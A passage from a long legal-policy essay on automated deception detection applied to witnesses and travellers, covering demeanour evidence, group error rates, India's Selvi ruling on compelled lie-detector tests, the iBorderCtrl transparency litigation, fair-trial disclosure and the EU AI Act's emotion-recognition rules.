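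The best-known English criticism of relying on demeanour comes from *SS (Sri Lanka)*, a 2018 asylum case about a long delay between a hearing and the judge's decision. A judge may forget how a witness behaved during such a delay, but Lord Justice Leggatt, who later wrote *Would you believe it?*, thought this mattered little. He warned that judges who give significant weight to demeanour risk reaching conclusions that have no rational basis or reflect their own prejudices. He said they should instead consider whether the account is consistent with the other evidence and with what the witness has said before.

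This is now close to official teaching in England. A family court judgment from later that year, quoted on the legal blog Suesspicious Minds, reports that the Judicial College trains judges to be "very circumspect" about demeanour. A reader of Civil Litigation Brief's *Witness demeanour not that important* (2018) objected that jurors often decide a criminal case on the defendant's demeanour as soon as they see him, and sarcastically suggested that defendants might testify out of sight while an actor speaks their words. The objection is probably right about many jurors, but that makes Leggatt's warning more important, since nobody trains jurors to be circumspect.

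### What live observation is good for

Watching a witness can be useful even if it doesn't reveal lies. A cross-examiner who sees a puzzled look can rephrase the question, and one who sees alarm can ask a follow-up. McLachlin relied on this point and quoted a New Zealand judge who had considered whether witnesses could testify in burkas. That judge described witnesses who move from calm speech to "an excited gabble", or whose look shows they had hoped to avoid a question.

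This is a better argument than the claim that judges can see honesty, because the lawyer uses the reaction only to choose the next question, and the answer can then be checked. The founder of TruthOrLie defends that app in the same way. The weakness in both cases is that honest people also talk too fast when a question frightens or offends them, and jurors who saw the reaction may remember it even after the follow-up question has led nowhere. A niqab also hides only some of these cues. Abella noted that the lawyer can still see a veiled witness's eyes and gestures, hear her voice and, above all, test her answers.

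Another argument is that people find it harder to lie about someone while facing them. An Ontario judge, quoted by Abella, accepted that this might be true but said that eye contact can also make it harder for a witness to tell the truth. In any case, a witness in a niqab can still see the accused.

LeBel's argument about communication doesn't depend on detecting lies. Someone may reasonably want to face the person whose evidence could send him to prison, and the public may trust a trial more if it can see who is speaking. A court could accept this and still hold that nobody should infer honesty from the witness's expression. The argument doesn't support using software to score deception, because a score adds nothing to the encounter between the people in the room.

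### Witnesses whose behaviour is unusual

Relying on demeanour in court disadvantages some people more than others. In an overview for The Conversation, a researcher on nonverbal communication reports that police officers, prosecutors and judges regularly associate looking away with lying, although no nonverbal behaviour is a reliable sign of it. Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable and look away whether or not they are lying. An official who takes looking away as a sign of lying will therefore tend to disbelieve honest autistic witnesses more often than other honest witnesses.

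Trauma can have a similar effect. Some people describe an assault in a flat, detached voice, which a juror may take as a sign of indifference or lying. Others stay calm while describing the main events and become distressed over a detail that seems trivial to others. A person who has had a stroke may be unable to move one side of the face. Some witnesses come from places where it is rude to look a person in authority in the eye.

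An interpreter changes a witness's demeanour in several ways, some of which help the witness. Abella quoted Alberta's appeal court, which observed that interpreters usually speak calmly and professionally, so the judge may hear an angry answer in a calm voice. An interpreter may also improve the wording. A witness who understands some English gets extra time to think while the interpreter translates the question, but a judge may mistake the pauses for evasion. Software that measures pauses and pitch would also have to work out whose voice it was analysing.

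In Tim Levine's experiments, observers judging whether a speaker was lying were right only about half as often when the speaker's manner did not match their honesty as when it did. The mismatched speakers included both liars who seemed honest and honest people who seemed to be lying, and Levine did not select speakers for autism, trauma or disability. But any condition that makes an honest witness look dishonest creates the same mismatch.

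Courts already accept many witnesses whose demeanour is hard to read. Abella's examples include people who testify by telephone and people with speech impairments. In one case the Supreme Court admitted what a three-year-old had told her mother, although the child never testified. Abella wrote that no court had disqualified a witness because a stroke or an illness made their demeanour harder to assess. She saw no reason to treat a veil differently. LeBel replied that courts help disabled people to communicate more fully, whereas a niqab limits communication.

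Face-reading software fits badly with this tolerance. A judge who can't read a witness's face can still listen to the answers and compare them with the documents. A program that measures the face may produce no score or a misleading one, and Silent Talker stopped working when a participant wore glasses. If courts came to rely on such scores, lawyers would have a new reason to ask that witnesses remove their veils, and perhaps their glasses.

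### Would software be fairer?

There is a serious argument that software would treat these witnesses more fairly than judges do. It applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't get tired or dislike a witness. More importantly, researchers can measure its mistakes. A judge who has misread autistic witnesses for twenty years will probably never find out, whereas a developer can run a program on a thousand recordings, discover the problem and try to correct it. A known error rate would be a poor reason to reject a machine while accepting human errors that nobody has counted, but the writer in Slaw suspects that courts will do this.

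But applying the same rule to everyone can produce very different error rates for different groups. Suppose a program scores the answers of two groups of witnesses. In each group, lies score one point higher on average than true answers, and the scores for lies and for true answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. However, people in Group B look away more, so their scores average one point higher than Group A's for both lies and true answers. The developer sets the threshold so that the program flags 5% of true answers in Group A. Each group gives 1,000 answers, including 100 lies.

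| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True answers flagged | 45 of 900 (5%) | 234 of 900 (26%) |
| Lies flagged | 26 of 100 (26%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 37% | 21% |

The program wrongly flags honest people five times as often in Group B as in Group A, but its ROC AUC for separating lies from true answers is 0.76 in both groups. A developer who checked only the AUC would miss the problem, and could also miss it by checking only the overall error rate if Group B were small. If Group B supplied 5% of the true answers in a test, the program would flag about 6% of all true answers, hardly more than the 5% for Group A alone.

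The developer could set a higher threshold for Group B, but the program would then need information about who belongs to it. A witness might have to disclose a diagnosis to the opposing side to get a fair score, and some people have no diagnosis to disclose. Comparing witnesses with their own usual behaviour would remove the constant one-point difference without any disclosure, but it would not remove a difference in how people react to hostile questions.

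A program trained on verdicts can also learn jurors' prejudices, including any against people who avoid eye contact. A judge who makes this kind of mistake can hear evidence about a witness's condition and reconsider, which a program can do only if someone has designed it to.

Some techniques might avoid the problem of unusual expressions. Slaw describes the work of Kang Lee, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, who uses an ordinary video camera to estimate changes in blood flow beneath the skin of the face. Lee said in a 2016 talk that this could detect lies with about 85% accuracy. In principle, it could treat a witness who avoids eye contact or has a stiff face more fairly than a judge would. But the method has to distinguish blood from melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, so a developer would have to show that it works equally well for all skin colours. Slaw also cites research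 that found cultural differences in emotional arousal. Blood flow is at best a sign of emotion, which an honest trauma survivor may feel more strongly than a practised liar.

To show that a program is fair to witnesses, its developer would need to publish the false positive rate for each group at the threshold customers use, along with the share of lies the program catches in each group. The test recordings should show people under real questioning, with labels that don't come from verdicts. The groups would also have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10% at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need about 435 honest speakers in each group, with one statement from each. The Real-life Trial dataset has fewer than 60 speakers in total.

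Developers' published figures for the systems closest to court use fall well short of this. TruthOrLie gives a single figure, "over 70%", for everyone. Lexitas argues that cultural differences don't affect its scores, but it doesn't support this with error rates. *LegalEye* goes further and reports separate accuracies for speakers of English, Spanish and Tagalog. But those figures come from different sets of videos, so they don't show whether the system treats similar witnesses alike. They also don't measure its errors on witnesses who are autistic, have had a stroke or speak through an interpreter.

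## Selvi v. State of Karnataka and compelled testing

Some people would object to having software analyse them even if its developer published error rates for every group of witnesses. In Selvi v. State of Karnataka (2010), the Supreme Court of India considered a similar objection to three older methods: questioning under a sedative drug, the polygraph and brain-wave tests. It ruled that the state may not force anyone to undergo them. Much of the court's reasoning also applies to face-reading cameras, although the judges did not discuss them.

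### A brain test in a murder trial

An Indian court had already convicted someone based partly on such a test. Aditi Sharma left her fiancé, Udit Bharati, for Pravin Khandelwal, and Bharati later died of arsenic poisoning. Prosecutors alleged that Sharma had given him poisoned *prasad*, a religious food offering. According to Wooster, Sharma agreed to a Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature (BEOS) test in *State of Maharashtra v. Sharma*.

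Finding Dulcinea reports that Sharma sat quietly in a cap with 32 electrodes while someone read out a first-person account of the crime. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, the examiner mixes statements such as "I bought arsenic" with neutral ones such as "The sky is blue". A computer then looks for signs that the person is remembering an experience and not just understanding the words. The examiner concluded that Sharma had "experiential knowledge" of planning the murder and buying the arsenic.

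In June 2008 a judge in Pune cited the scan as proof of this knowledge and sentenced Sharma to life in prison. Carnegie Council's *Brain Scan Lie Detection* (2010) describes her as the first person convicted in this way. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the method pseudo-science in *India Using Brain Scans to Prove Guilt in Court* (2008).

Khandelwal also received a life sentence, but the Bombay High Court later released both defendants on bail. Murphy (2009) reports in *Update on Indian BEOS case* that the court found little evidence that Sharma had possessed the poisoned food and thought someone might have planted it. Neither bail order mentioned the brain test, so the High Court did not rule on whether such evidence was reliable.

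A test like this could mislead a court even if it detected memories perfectly. The Supreme Court later pointed out that an innocent bystander and a suspect who had learned the details of a crime from the police or the news would both recognise them. Someone accused of poisoning a former fiancé has probably imagined the alleged events many times before the test.

### Why the court treated the results as testimony

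Article 20(3) of India's constitution bars the state from compelling a person accused of an offence "to be a witness" against themselves. The government's lawyers argued that the polygraph and the brain test fell outside this rule because their results don't depend on anything the subject says.

They had some support from a 1961 decision in which the same court let the police compel suspects to give fingerprints and handwriting samples. The majority reasoned that being a witness means conveying personal knowledge in speech or writing. A fingerprint conveys no knowledge, and the police use it only to compare with another print.

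Chief Justice K.G. Balakrishnan wrote the 2010 judgment in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* for a three-judge bench. He easily classed narcoanalysis as testimony, because the drugged subject talks. For the other two tests, he reasoned that people can convey knowledge without words, for example by nodding or pointing. An examiner who reads someone's pulse or brain waves is likewise trying to learn what that person knows or believes. Balakrishnan concluded that because the subject cannot control these responses, the test takes away the choice between speaking and staying silent. He did not think the lack of control made the responses physical evidence.

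He found support in *Schmerber v. California* (1966). In that case, the US Supreme Court allowed the police to take a driver's blood without consent, but warned that lie detectors might be different because they measure the body to obtain responses that are "essentially testimonial".

Balakrishnan also rejected the argument that forced testing was acceptable because nobody knows beforehand whether the result will help or harm the subject. The same is true of any police question, and people may still refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them.

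### Liberty and the privacy of the mind

The rule against self-incrimination doesn't cover every harm a test can cause. The police might use a result to justify harassing someone they never charge. The court therefore also relied on Article 21, which protects personal liberty.

Indian law lets the police invade a suspect's physical privacy through measures such as searches and medical examinations. The relevant statute listed blood, hair and other bodily samples, and then "such other tests". The government wanted this phrase to include lie detection, but Balakrishnan read it as covering only physical evidence like the items listed. He held that no statute authorised forcible interference with a person's mental processes, and that such interference violated their privacy. He also classed it as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, although the tests cause little physical pain.

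Supporters had argued that the tests would give the police an alternative to beating suspects. Balakrishnan replied that the tests would only replace one kind of improper behaviour with another.

Some of his other objections concerned the fairness of trials. A lawyer can advise a client not to answer a question, but this advice is useless if a machine reads the client's reactions. India has no juries, so a judge who excludes a test result has still seen it and may remember it when deciding on guilt. An official forensic manual had called for polygraph tests on people who reported sexual offences, but the court also held that nobody could force a victim to take one.

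### Tests with consent

The court did allow voluntary tests, under guidelines that India's National Human Rights Commission had published in 2000. The person must have access to a lawyer, and a magistrate must record their consent. An independent agency, such as a hospital, must carry out the test with a lawyer present.

Even then, the result itself is not admissible, because the person tested has no conscious control over their responses. Someone under ordinary questioning can decide before each answer whether to go on, while someone who agrees to a polygraph decides only once, at the start. But prosecutors may use evidence that the police find with the help of a voluntary test. If a drugged suspect reveals where a knife is hidden, for example, the knife may be admissible. Under these rules, Sharma's agreement would not have made her brain scan admissible.

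Some judges have been slow to follow *Selvi*. In 2023 Amlesh Kumar, whose wife had been missing for more than a year, applied to the Patna High Court for bail. A police officer promised the court she would arrange narcoanalysis for all the accused, and for other witnesses if necessary, and the court accepted. In *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, the Indian law teacher Shantanu Pachauri (2025) criticises the High Court for defying settled law. The Supreme Court had already rebuked another High Court for ordering narcoanalysis, lie-detector and brain-mapping tests in a bail case.

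On 9 June 2025 the Supreme Court set the Patna order aside. In *Amlesh Kumar Versus The State of Bihar*, Justice Sanjay Karol (2025) accepted that the police may need modern techniques, but said their use must not violate constitutional rights. He added that a court cannot convict someone solely on the report of a voluntary test, or solely on information found through one.

Karol also settled whether defendants can insist on a test. The Rajasthan High Court had allowed a defendant to seek narcoanalysis as part of the right to present a defence, while six other High Courts had considered the circumstances of each request. Karol held that a defendant may take the test when presenting defence evidence, but only if the court is satisfied about matters such as free consent and safeguards. It is unclear how much a defendant would gain, because the result would still be inadmissible under *Selvi*.

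### Is an expression like a fingerprint?

If an Indian court began using ordinary courtroom video to score defendants and witnesses for deception, the government could argue that a facial expression is physical evidence. The police may photograph suspects, and American cases cited in *Selvi* allow the authorities to make a defendant stand, walk or perform a particular gesture. The camera doesn't touch anyone, and it records a face that everyone in the room can see.

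Opponents could reply that a fingerprint stays the same whatever its owner is thinking, whereas the software measures an expression because it may depend on the person's thoughts. The purpose is also different. Comparing footage of a defendant's face with a photograph from the crime scene would use the face like a fingerprint, while scoring that footage for deception would be an attempt to discover whether the defendant believed their own answers.

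*Selvi* mostly supports the opponents, because Balakrishnan's reasoning depends on what the examiner infers, not on how the equipment works. He wrote that the concern with non-invasive brain scans was less about how examiners conduct them than about the consequences for the people tested. He also quoted a Canadian case, *Horvath v. R* (1979), in which a police officer's voice and manner had put a 17-year-old murder suspect into a mild hypnotic state. The officer apparently never touched the suspect, but one judge called this an intrusion into "the privacy of his own mind".

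The court's reasoning about confinement would also help the government. The court gave weight to the fact that the police must physically confine someone to carry out these tests. A witness who has obeyed a summons is already lawfully in the courtroom, and a camera would not confine them further.

Balakrishnan also quoted two American scholars, Ronald Allen and Kristin Mace, who think the right against self-incrimination protects the products of thought but not simple reactions such as fear. They would extend it to the results of a forced polygraph. On their theory, a program that labelled an answer "deceptive" would probably violate the right, while one that reported only "fear" might not. A vendor could exploit this by renaming its deception score a stress score.

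The judgment doesn't explain how its reasoning applies to human observers. A judge who sees a defendant flinch and infers guilt is also using the body to learn about the mind, yet this is not usually called compelled testimony. One possible distinction is that software can measure things people cannot see, such as slight changes in blood flow, but that would not apply to a program that analysed only visible expressions.

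The court saw the right against self-incrimination as protecting both the reliability of evidence and people's freedom to decide whether to speak. Recent systems are only about 60% accurate on unfamiliar recordings, so they reveal little about anyone's mind, but the evidence they produce is unreliable. More accurate systems would still threaten mental privacy, because they would take away people's freedom to decide whether to speak.

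### The defendant and the witness

How much these arguments help someone depends on whether they had a right to stay silent. The table shows the rules the court described in 2010.

| Person | Must they answer? | Can the answer be used against them? |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant at trial | No, and the judge may not hold their silence against them | Yes, if they choose to testify |
| Suspect or witness questioned by the police | Yes, unless the answer could expose them to a criminal charge | Not if the police compelled a self-incriminating answer |
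| Witness at trial | Yes, even if the answer is incriminating | Only in a prosecution for giving false evidence |

A defendant who stays silent still has to sit in view of the camera. If software scored the defendant's face while a prosecutor described the crime, the procedure would closely resemble Sharma's brain test. Tiandy markets a contactless heart-rate monitor to Chinese courts that could be used in the same way. *Selvi* gives such a defendant a strong objection, because the software would undermine the decision to stay silent.

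An ordinary witness at trial has a weaker claim under Article 20(3), because the law already requires them to answer. Their compelled answers cannot be used against them except to prove that they gave false evidence. That exception creates a problem for automated analysis, because a deception score is meant to show that a witness lied.

The witness could also rely on mental privacy. The government might reply that a person under oath has no right to lie, so an accurate lie detector would reveal only what the witness already had a duty to disclose. This is reasonable if the machine detects only lies. But emotion-reading software might also expose a witness's grief or their dislike of a relative, and the duty to answer questions truthfully doesn't require the witness to reveal those feelings.

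The court banned forced tests "in the context of investigation in criminal cases or otherwise", which is broad enough to include witnesses. But it named only the three older techniques, so a later court would have to extend the ban to cameras. It is also unclear whether the ban would restrict a private lawyer using an app in a civil dispute. Balakrishnan described constitutional rights mainly as protection against the government, although he worried that accepting lie detectors in criminal justice would encourage their private use.

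### When refusing looks suspicious

Analysing only witnesses who agree may not avoid these problems, because their agreement may not be voluntary. The Human Rights Commission's guidelines contrast a suspect who asks for a lie-detector test with one whom the police tell, "If you want to clear your name, take a lie detector test". The second suspect may reasonably fear that refusing will look like an admission of guilt.

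The pressure to consent grows as more witnesses consent. Suppose 10 of 100 witnesses intend to lie, and eight of those 10 refuse the analysis. If 30 of the 90 honest witnesses also refuse because they don't trust the software, liars make up only eight of the 38 refusals (21%). If just five honest witnesses refuse, liars make up eight of the 13 refusals (62%), and honest people who object on principle would look much more suspicious.

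*Selvi* reduces the pressure on witnesses to agree to testing by making even voluntary results inadmissible, so a witness cannot use a good score to impress the judge. A court that wanted to admit voluntary scores would at least have to stop the judge or jury from learning who had refused.

Covert analysis avoids putting pressure on witnesses, but a witness who doesn't know about the software cannot refuse it. Covert analysis also could not comply with the Indian guidelines, which require the police to explain the test and a magistrate to record the person's consent.

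Article 20(3) may not prohibit covert analysis, because it applies only to compulsion. A suspect who talks freely in front of a hidden camera has not been forced to do anything. The judges in *Selvi* did not have to consider this, since people know when they are taking a polygraph test. Mental privacy would be a better basis for an objection, because a person who doesn't know about the analysis has not agreed to it.

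## iBorderCtrl and the right to examine the machine

To dispute the result, a witness who has agreed to be analysed by software needs to know how the software works and how often it makes mistakes. Patrick Breyer, a German digital-rights activist who later sat in the European Parliament, spent four and a half years in the EU courts trying to get this information about iBorderCtrl, a publicly funded project that tested a lie detector on travellers.

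### An interview with a virtual border guard

iBorderCtrl ran from September 2016 to August 2019 on about €4.5 million of EU research money, a budget that Meyer (2018), in *AI Lie Detector*, reported before the trials began. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's summary on the EU's research website, says it was meant to speed up land borders and reduce "subjective errors by human agents". The lie detector was one of several components, alongside face matching, palm scans and document checks. It came from Manchester Metropolitan University, whose researchers had developed Silent Talker.

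The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how the interview worked. Before the journey, the traveller logged on to a website and uploaded an image of their passport. An on-screen man in a navy uniform then asked about topics such as citizenship and the purpose of the trip, while software used the webcam to look for signs of lying. The traveller received a code, which a guard scanned at the border to see a score out of 100. The system rated someone "medium risk" or "high risk" depending on how many answers it had classed as false.

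The developers had tested the lie detector on very few people. Patrick Breyer's application to the court, *Klage iBorderControl* (2019), cites their 2018 paper, in which 30 people went through a truthful or deceptive scenario about packing a suitcase. The system recognised 75.5% of the true answers and 73.6% of the false ones. The Intercept puts the number of participants at 32 and reports that the researchers acknowledged having fewer women than men, and fewer Asian or Arab participants than white Europeans.

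A reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system classed four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out.

This is roughly what the developers' own figures imply. With a specificity of 75.5%, the system would wrongly flag an average of 3.9 of an honest traveller's 16 answers. If the errors are independent, 58% of honest travellers would get at least four flags.

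The score of 48 is harder to explain, because it was not simply the share of answers the system accepted, which was 12 of the reporter's 16, or 75%. The score may have given some questions more weight, or included something other than the answers. A traveller would need to know what the score measured before disputing it.

Novara Media's *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (2019) reports that travellers could volunteer for the interview over nine months at the borders between Hungary and Serbia, Latvia and Russia, and Greece and North Macedonia. CORDIS says the work "validated the basic concept" and calls some results promising, but gives no accuracy figure. According to *iBorderCtrl*, Patrick Breyer's own account of the dispute, the EU's home affairs commissioner later admitted that the project had not evaluated how many people the system classed as potential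 liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for some groups.

The project's defenders pointed out that a person still made the decision. Keeley Crockett of Manchester Metropolitan University, quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Set To Test AI Guards To Protect External Borders*, said the system only "provides a risk score". The project argued on its website that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary. This is a poor argument, since a program can misjudge one group of volunteers more often than another.

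The European Commission's main defence was that iBorderCtrl was only research. Answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, Johansson (2020) described deception detection as one of several components the project had studied. This defence is partly reasonable, because researchers have to try a method to find out whether it works, but a trial that doesn't measure the error rate can't show this. The partners were also thinking beyond research. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reports that Breyer recovered the blacked-out parts of a project document, which showed that the project's leader had presented the results to Frontex, the EU's border agency.

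### How close this was to testimony

iBorderCtrl was a border system, and nobody proposed using it in court. But its format was close to testimony. Someone asked a series of questions, a program judged each answer, and an official who had to decide whom to believe received the result.

In some ways the border was an easier setting than a courtroom. Every traveller could hear much the same questions from the same calm figure, so researchers could have compared many people's answers to the same question. In cross-examination, the questions and the lawyer's tone change with each witness, and one answer affects the next. There is no obvious reason to expect a program that wrongly flags a quarter of true answers in a scripted interview to do better in court.

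The traveller was also at a disadvantage because the score went to the guard. According to CORDIS, the designers wanted to improve transparency for travellers, but The Intercept's reporter got her result only by making a formal request under data-protection law. Her printout showed the system's result, but not whether there was good reason to believe it, which was what Breyer wanted to know about the system.

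### What Breyer asked for and what he got

Breyer applied for the project's documents in November 2018 under the EU's access-to-documents law. The Research Executive Agency, which funded the project, considered 15 documents. One was already public. The agency released parts of three and refused the other 11. Breyer sued in March 2019.

The agency argued that the documents contained the partners' commercial know-how. It said that competitors could learn the partners' weak points before bidding against them, or copy their methods, and that investors might lose interest and the partners' reputations might suffer. It also feared that researchers would stop joining EU projects if outsiders could read their confidential reports.

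The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021) gave Breyer a partial victory. The judges read the confidential versions, which Breyer was not allowed to see, and separated general information from information about the project's own technology.

| Information | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|
| General discussion of border policy, the law and the ethics of automated lie detection | Refusal overturned |
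| National border procedures and the state of existing technology | Refusal mostly overturned |
| Appointment papers of the ethics adviser, without personal data | Refusal overturned |
| The project's analysis of profiling, stigma, false positives and false negatives | Stayed closed |
| How the law applied to the project's own tools | Stayed closed |
| Progress reports on the technical work | Stayed closed |

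The judges read the documents and rejected some of the agency's reasons for withholding them. The agency had said that the ethics adviser's papers assessed the project's tools, but the judges found a CV and a letter accepting the job. They also rejected the argument that ethical concerns were a commercial secret, because anyone who knew the project's purpose could see that it raised such concerns.

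Even commercial information must be disclosed if there is an overriding public interest, and Breyer argued that there was. The court accepted that people had an interest in debating whether such technology was desirable and whether public money should pay for it. But it held that the results the partners had to publish were enough for this debate, since iBorderCtrl was only a research project. *EU*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, objected that this would delay democratic oversight until projects were over. The court's reasoning also depends on the published results being informative, but the project's public summary gives no error rate for the lie detector.

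Breyer appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which dismissed his case on 7 September 2023. DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains that he no longer disputed that the information was commercial and argued only that secrecy should not prevail. The court found two mistakes in the General Court's earlier judgment. The General Court had relied on the right of governments and EU bodies to request the results, although they must keep what they receive confidential. It had also relied on the partners' legal duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that a duty does not show that anyone has complied with it, and so cannot justify withholding the documents needed to check. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because both concerned additional reasons that the judgment did not depend on.

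After the 2021 judgment, the agency released many documents with considerable redactions. The project's discussion of false positives remained secret, although it may not have contained much, since the pilots apparently never measured them. Patrick Breyer claims some success for the future in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, where he reads the 2023 ruling as confirming that a project's results are not automatically trade secrets.

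EU courts sometimes put openness ahead of commercial interests. FRA's *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024) records that the Court of Justice ordered access to technical standards for products because they formed part of EU law, which people must be able to read. By contrast, Chambers' *EU General Court* describes a ruling that kept some technical data about a Covid vaccine confidential, partly because most of the important information was already public.

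### When the score is evidence

Breyer asked for the documents as a member of the public, so he had to show that the public's interest outweighed the companies'. A defendant whose opponent relies on a deception score has a much stronger claim under the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Part of that right is *equality of arms*. In *Dombo Beheer v. the Netherlands* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights explained that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage. A company and a bank disagreed about an oral agreement between their representatives, and the Dutch courts let only the bank's representative testify. The Court found a violation.

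Two later cases are closer to the problem of a secret program. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), parents were suing over their daughter's death in hospital, and a court-appointed expert interviewed the staff without them. The parents could criticise the report afterwards, but the Court held that this was not enough, because the subject was beyond the judges' knowledge and the report was likely to dominate the case. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher mainly because he had allegedly used an encrypted messaging app. The Court found the trial unfair, partly because the defence never received the raw data and the Turkish courts did not provide adequate safeguards to make up for this.

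The reasoning in both cases applies well to a lie detector, though neither case involved one. A deception score is technical, a judge can't check it by looking at the witness, and it concerns whom to believe, which may decide the case.

Article 6 does not entitle a party to see everything. The Court has allowed prosecutors to withhold evidence to protect national security or a witness's safety, if this is strictly necessary and the judge compensates for the difficulty it causes the defence. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, because a prosecutor can choose not to use a particular company's software, and the company can choose not to sell it for use in trials, whereas a prosecutor can't reduce the danger to an informer.

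The right also belongs to the parties, so a witness who is not a party depends on one side's lawyers to challenge a score that marks them as deceptive and damages their reputation.

### What a party would need

To challenge a score properly, a party would need at least six things.

| Material | What the party could check |
|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Whether the examples include people like the witness, and who decided which of them were lying |
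| Error rates by group | How often the program flags honest people of the witness's age, language or medical condition |
| Threshold | How close the score was to the dividing line, and whether anyone moved that line |
| Software version | Whether the published tests used the same program |
| Raw recording | Whether lighting, compression or editing affected the measurements |
| Chance to rerun the program | Whether the same answer gets the same score again |

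Error rates by group are useful only if the number of people tested in each group is also reported. Suppose a developer tests one answer from each of five honest people with a particular condition, and the program flags none of them. The true false positive rate for people with that condition could still be as high as 45%, because a program with that rate would flag none of the five about one time in 20.

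To test how reliable a result is, a party's expert needs to know the threshold and be able to rerun the program. Suppose a witness scores 62, and the program calls anything above 60 "deceptive". The expert reruns it many times with trivial changes, such as starting the clip a few frames later, and finds that the scores follow a bell curve around 62 with a standard deviation of five points. About a third of the runs would fall below 60, and the program would no longer call the witness deceptive. Nobody could discover this from the original score alone, or from a compressed copy of a clip that the other side had already cut.

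Vendors update their software. If the program has changed since the deposition, a rerun would test a different version, so a court would have to order the vendor to keep the old one.

### Why questioning the operator is not enough

Cross-examining whoever ran the software would give a party only a limited way to challenge the score. The operator can say where the camera was, which file they uploaded and whether they tried more than once. But they can't say why the program flagged the answer, and catching them in a contradiction wouldn't make the score any less accurate.

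Questioning the developer would help more, especially about how the company chose its training data. But even the developers of a system like Silent Talker may not know why a particular answer got its score. A human expert can explain their reasoning, and a lawyer can look for weak steps in it. With a classifier, the useful questions are about how its output changes with its input, and answering them requires running it.

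Suppose a witness testifies for a day, and documents confirm 40 of their answers to difficult questions. The opposing expert runs the program on those answers, and it flags 12. That suggests a false positive rate of 30% for this witness under this kind of questioning, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The judge would learn more from this test than from an hour with the operator, and the vendor wouldn't have to reveal any code.

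### Could independent tests replace disclosure?

That example supports the vendors' best reply, that courts need proof that a program works, not access to its secrets. A modern classifier may contain millions of numbers that no lawyer could interpret. Handing over the training videos would expose the people in them, and disclosing a detailed list of cues would help dishonest witnesses avoid those cues. An independent laboratory could instead test the program on recordings the company had never seen and publish the error rates for each group. The American reliability tests applied to Lorne Semrau's brain scans also focus mainly on whether a method works.

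Courts accept something like this for breath alcohol testers, which technicians can check against samples of known alcohol content. Nobody can produce a courtroom lie on demand to check behavioural analysis in the same way. Hardly any recordings of serious testimony have reliable labels, so for now vendors don't have the kind of evidence the reply describes.

The testers would also have to be independent and publish their findings. Breyer notes that the only scientific assessments of iBorderCtrl's lie detector came from the university whose researchers had patented the technology and were selling it through a company. The Commission said that independent experts had reviewed the proposal and confirmed its scientific assumptions, but it refused to release their evaluation, so a party to a court case couldn't use it.

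If a trusted laboratory had published error rates for the exact version of the program in use, including for people like the witness, a party would have much less reason to demand all the training data. But those rates would be averages, and would not show whether a shadow or a badly cut clip had spoiled this recording. The party would still need the original recording, the threshold and the chance to rerun the program.

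A court could let the party's own expert inspect the remaining secrets under a duty of confidentiality. EU law has a related compromise for automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that a business claiming a trade secret may have to give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

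Inspection by a judge alone would work less well for a deception score. The General Court could read a document and recognise a CV, but a judge reading a technical file would probably not notice that every honest speaker in the training data had used a better camera. An expert working for the other side would have the knowledge and the motive to look for this. If the vendor won't allow even a confidential inspection, the judge can exclude the score and so protect the vendor's secrets.

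## How the EU AI Act treats witness analysis

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets rules for AI software, the companies that sell it and the people who use it, whereas a judge who excludes a deception score protects only the people in that case. The Act has no general ban on using AI to analyse witnesses. Its requirements depend mainly on what a program is for and who uses it, so a lie detector that the police may use only under strict conditions could be almost unregulated when a lawyer uses it.

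The Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, it bans nine practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and education. It permits high-risk systems but sets requirements for data, testing, documentation and human oversight. *Annex III* lists most high-risk uses. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, confirms that the Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

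Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding, according to their volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Details could therefore still change.

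### Is lying an emotion?

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This definition covers measurements of a witness's face, gaze, voice or heart rate, but not the words in a transcript.

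When a witness looks down, software might report the movement, an emotion or a lie. The Act's rules on emotion recognition clearly don't cover software that reports only the movement. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a program that detects "readily apparent expressions", such as a frown or a raised voice, is not an emotion recognition system unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion or intention. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile. The rules clearly do cover a program that reports that the witness was afraid. The Commission wants "emotion" read broadly, so that a vendor can't avoid the rules by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

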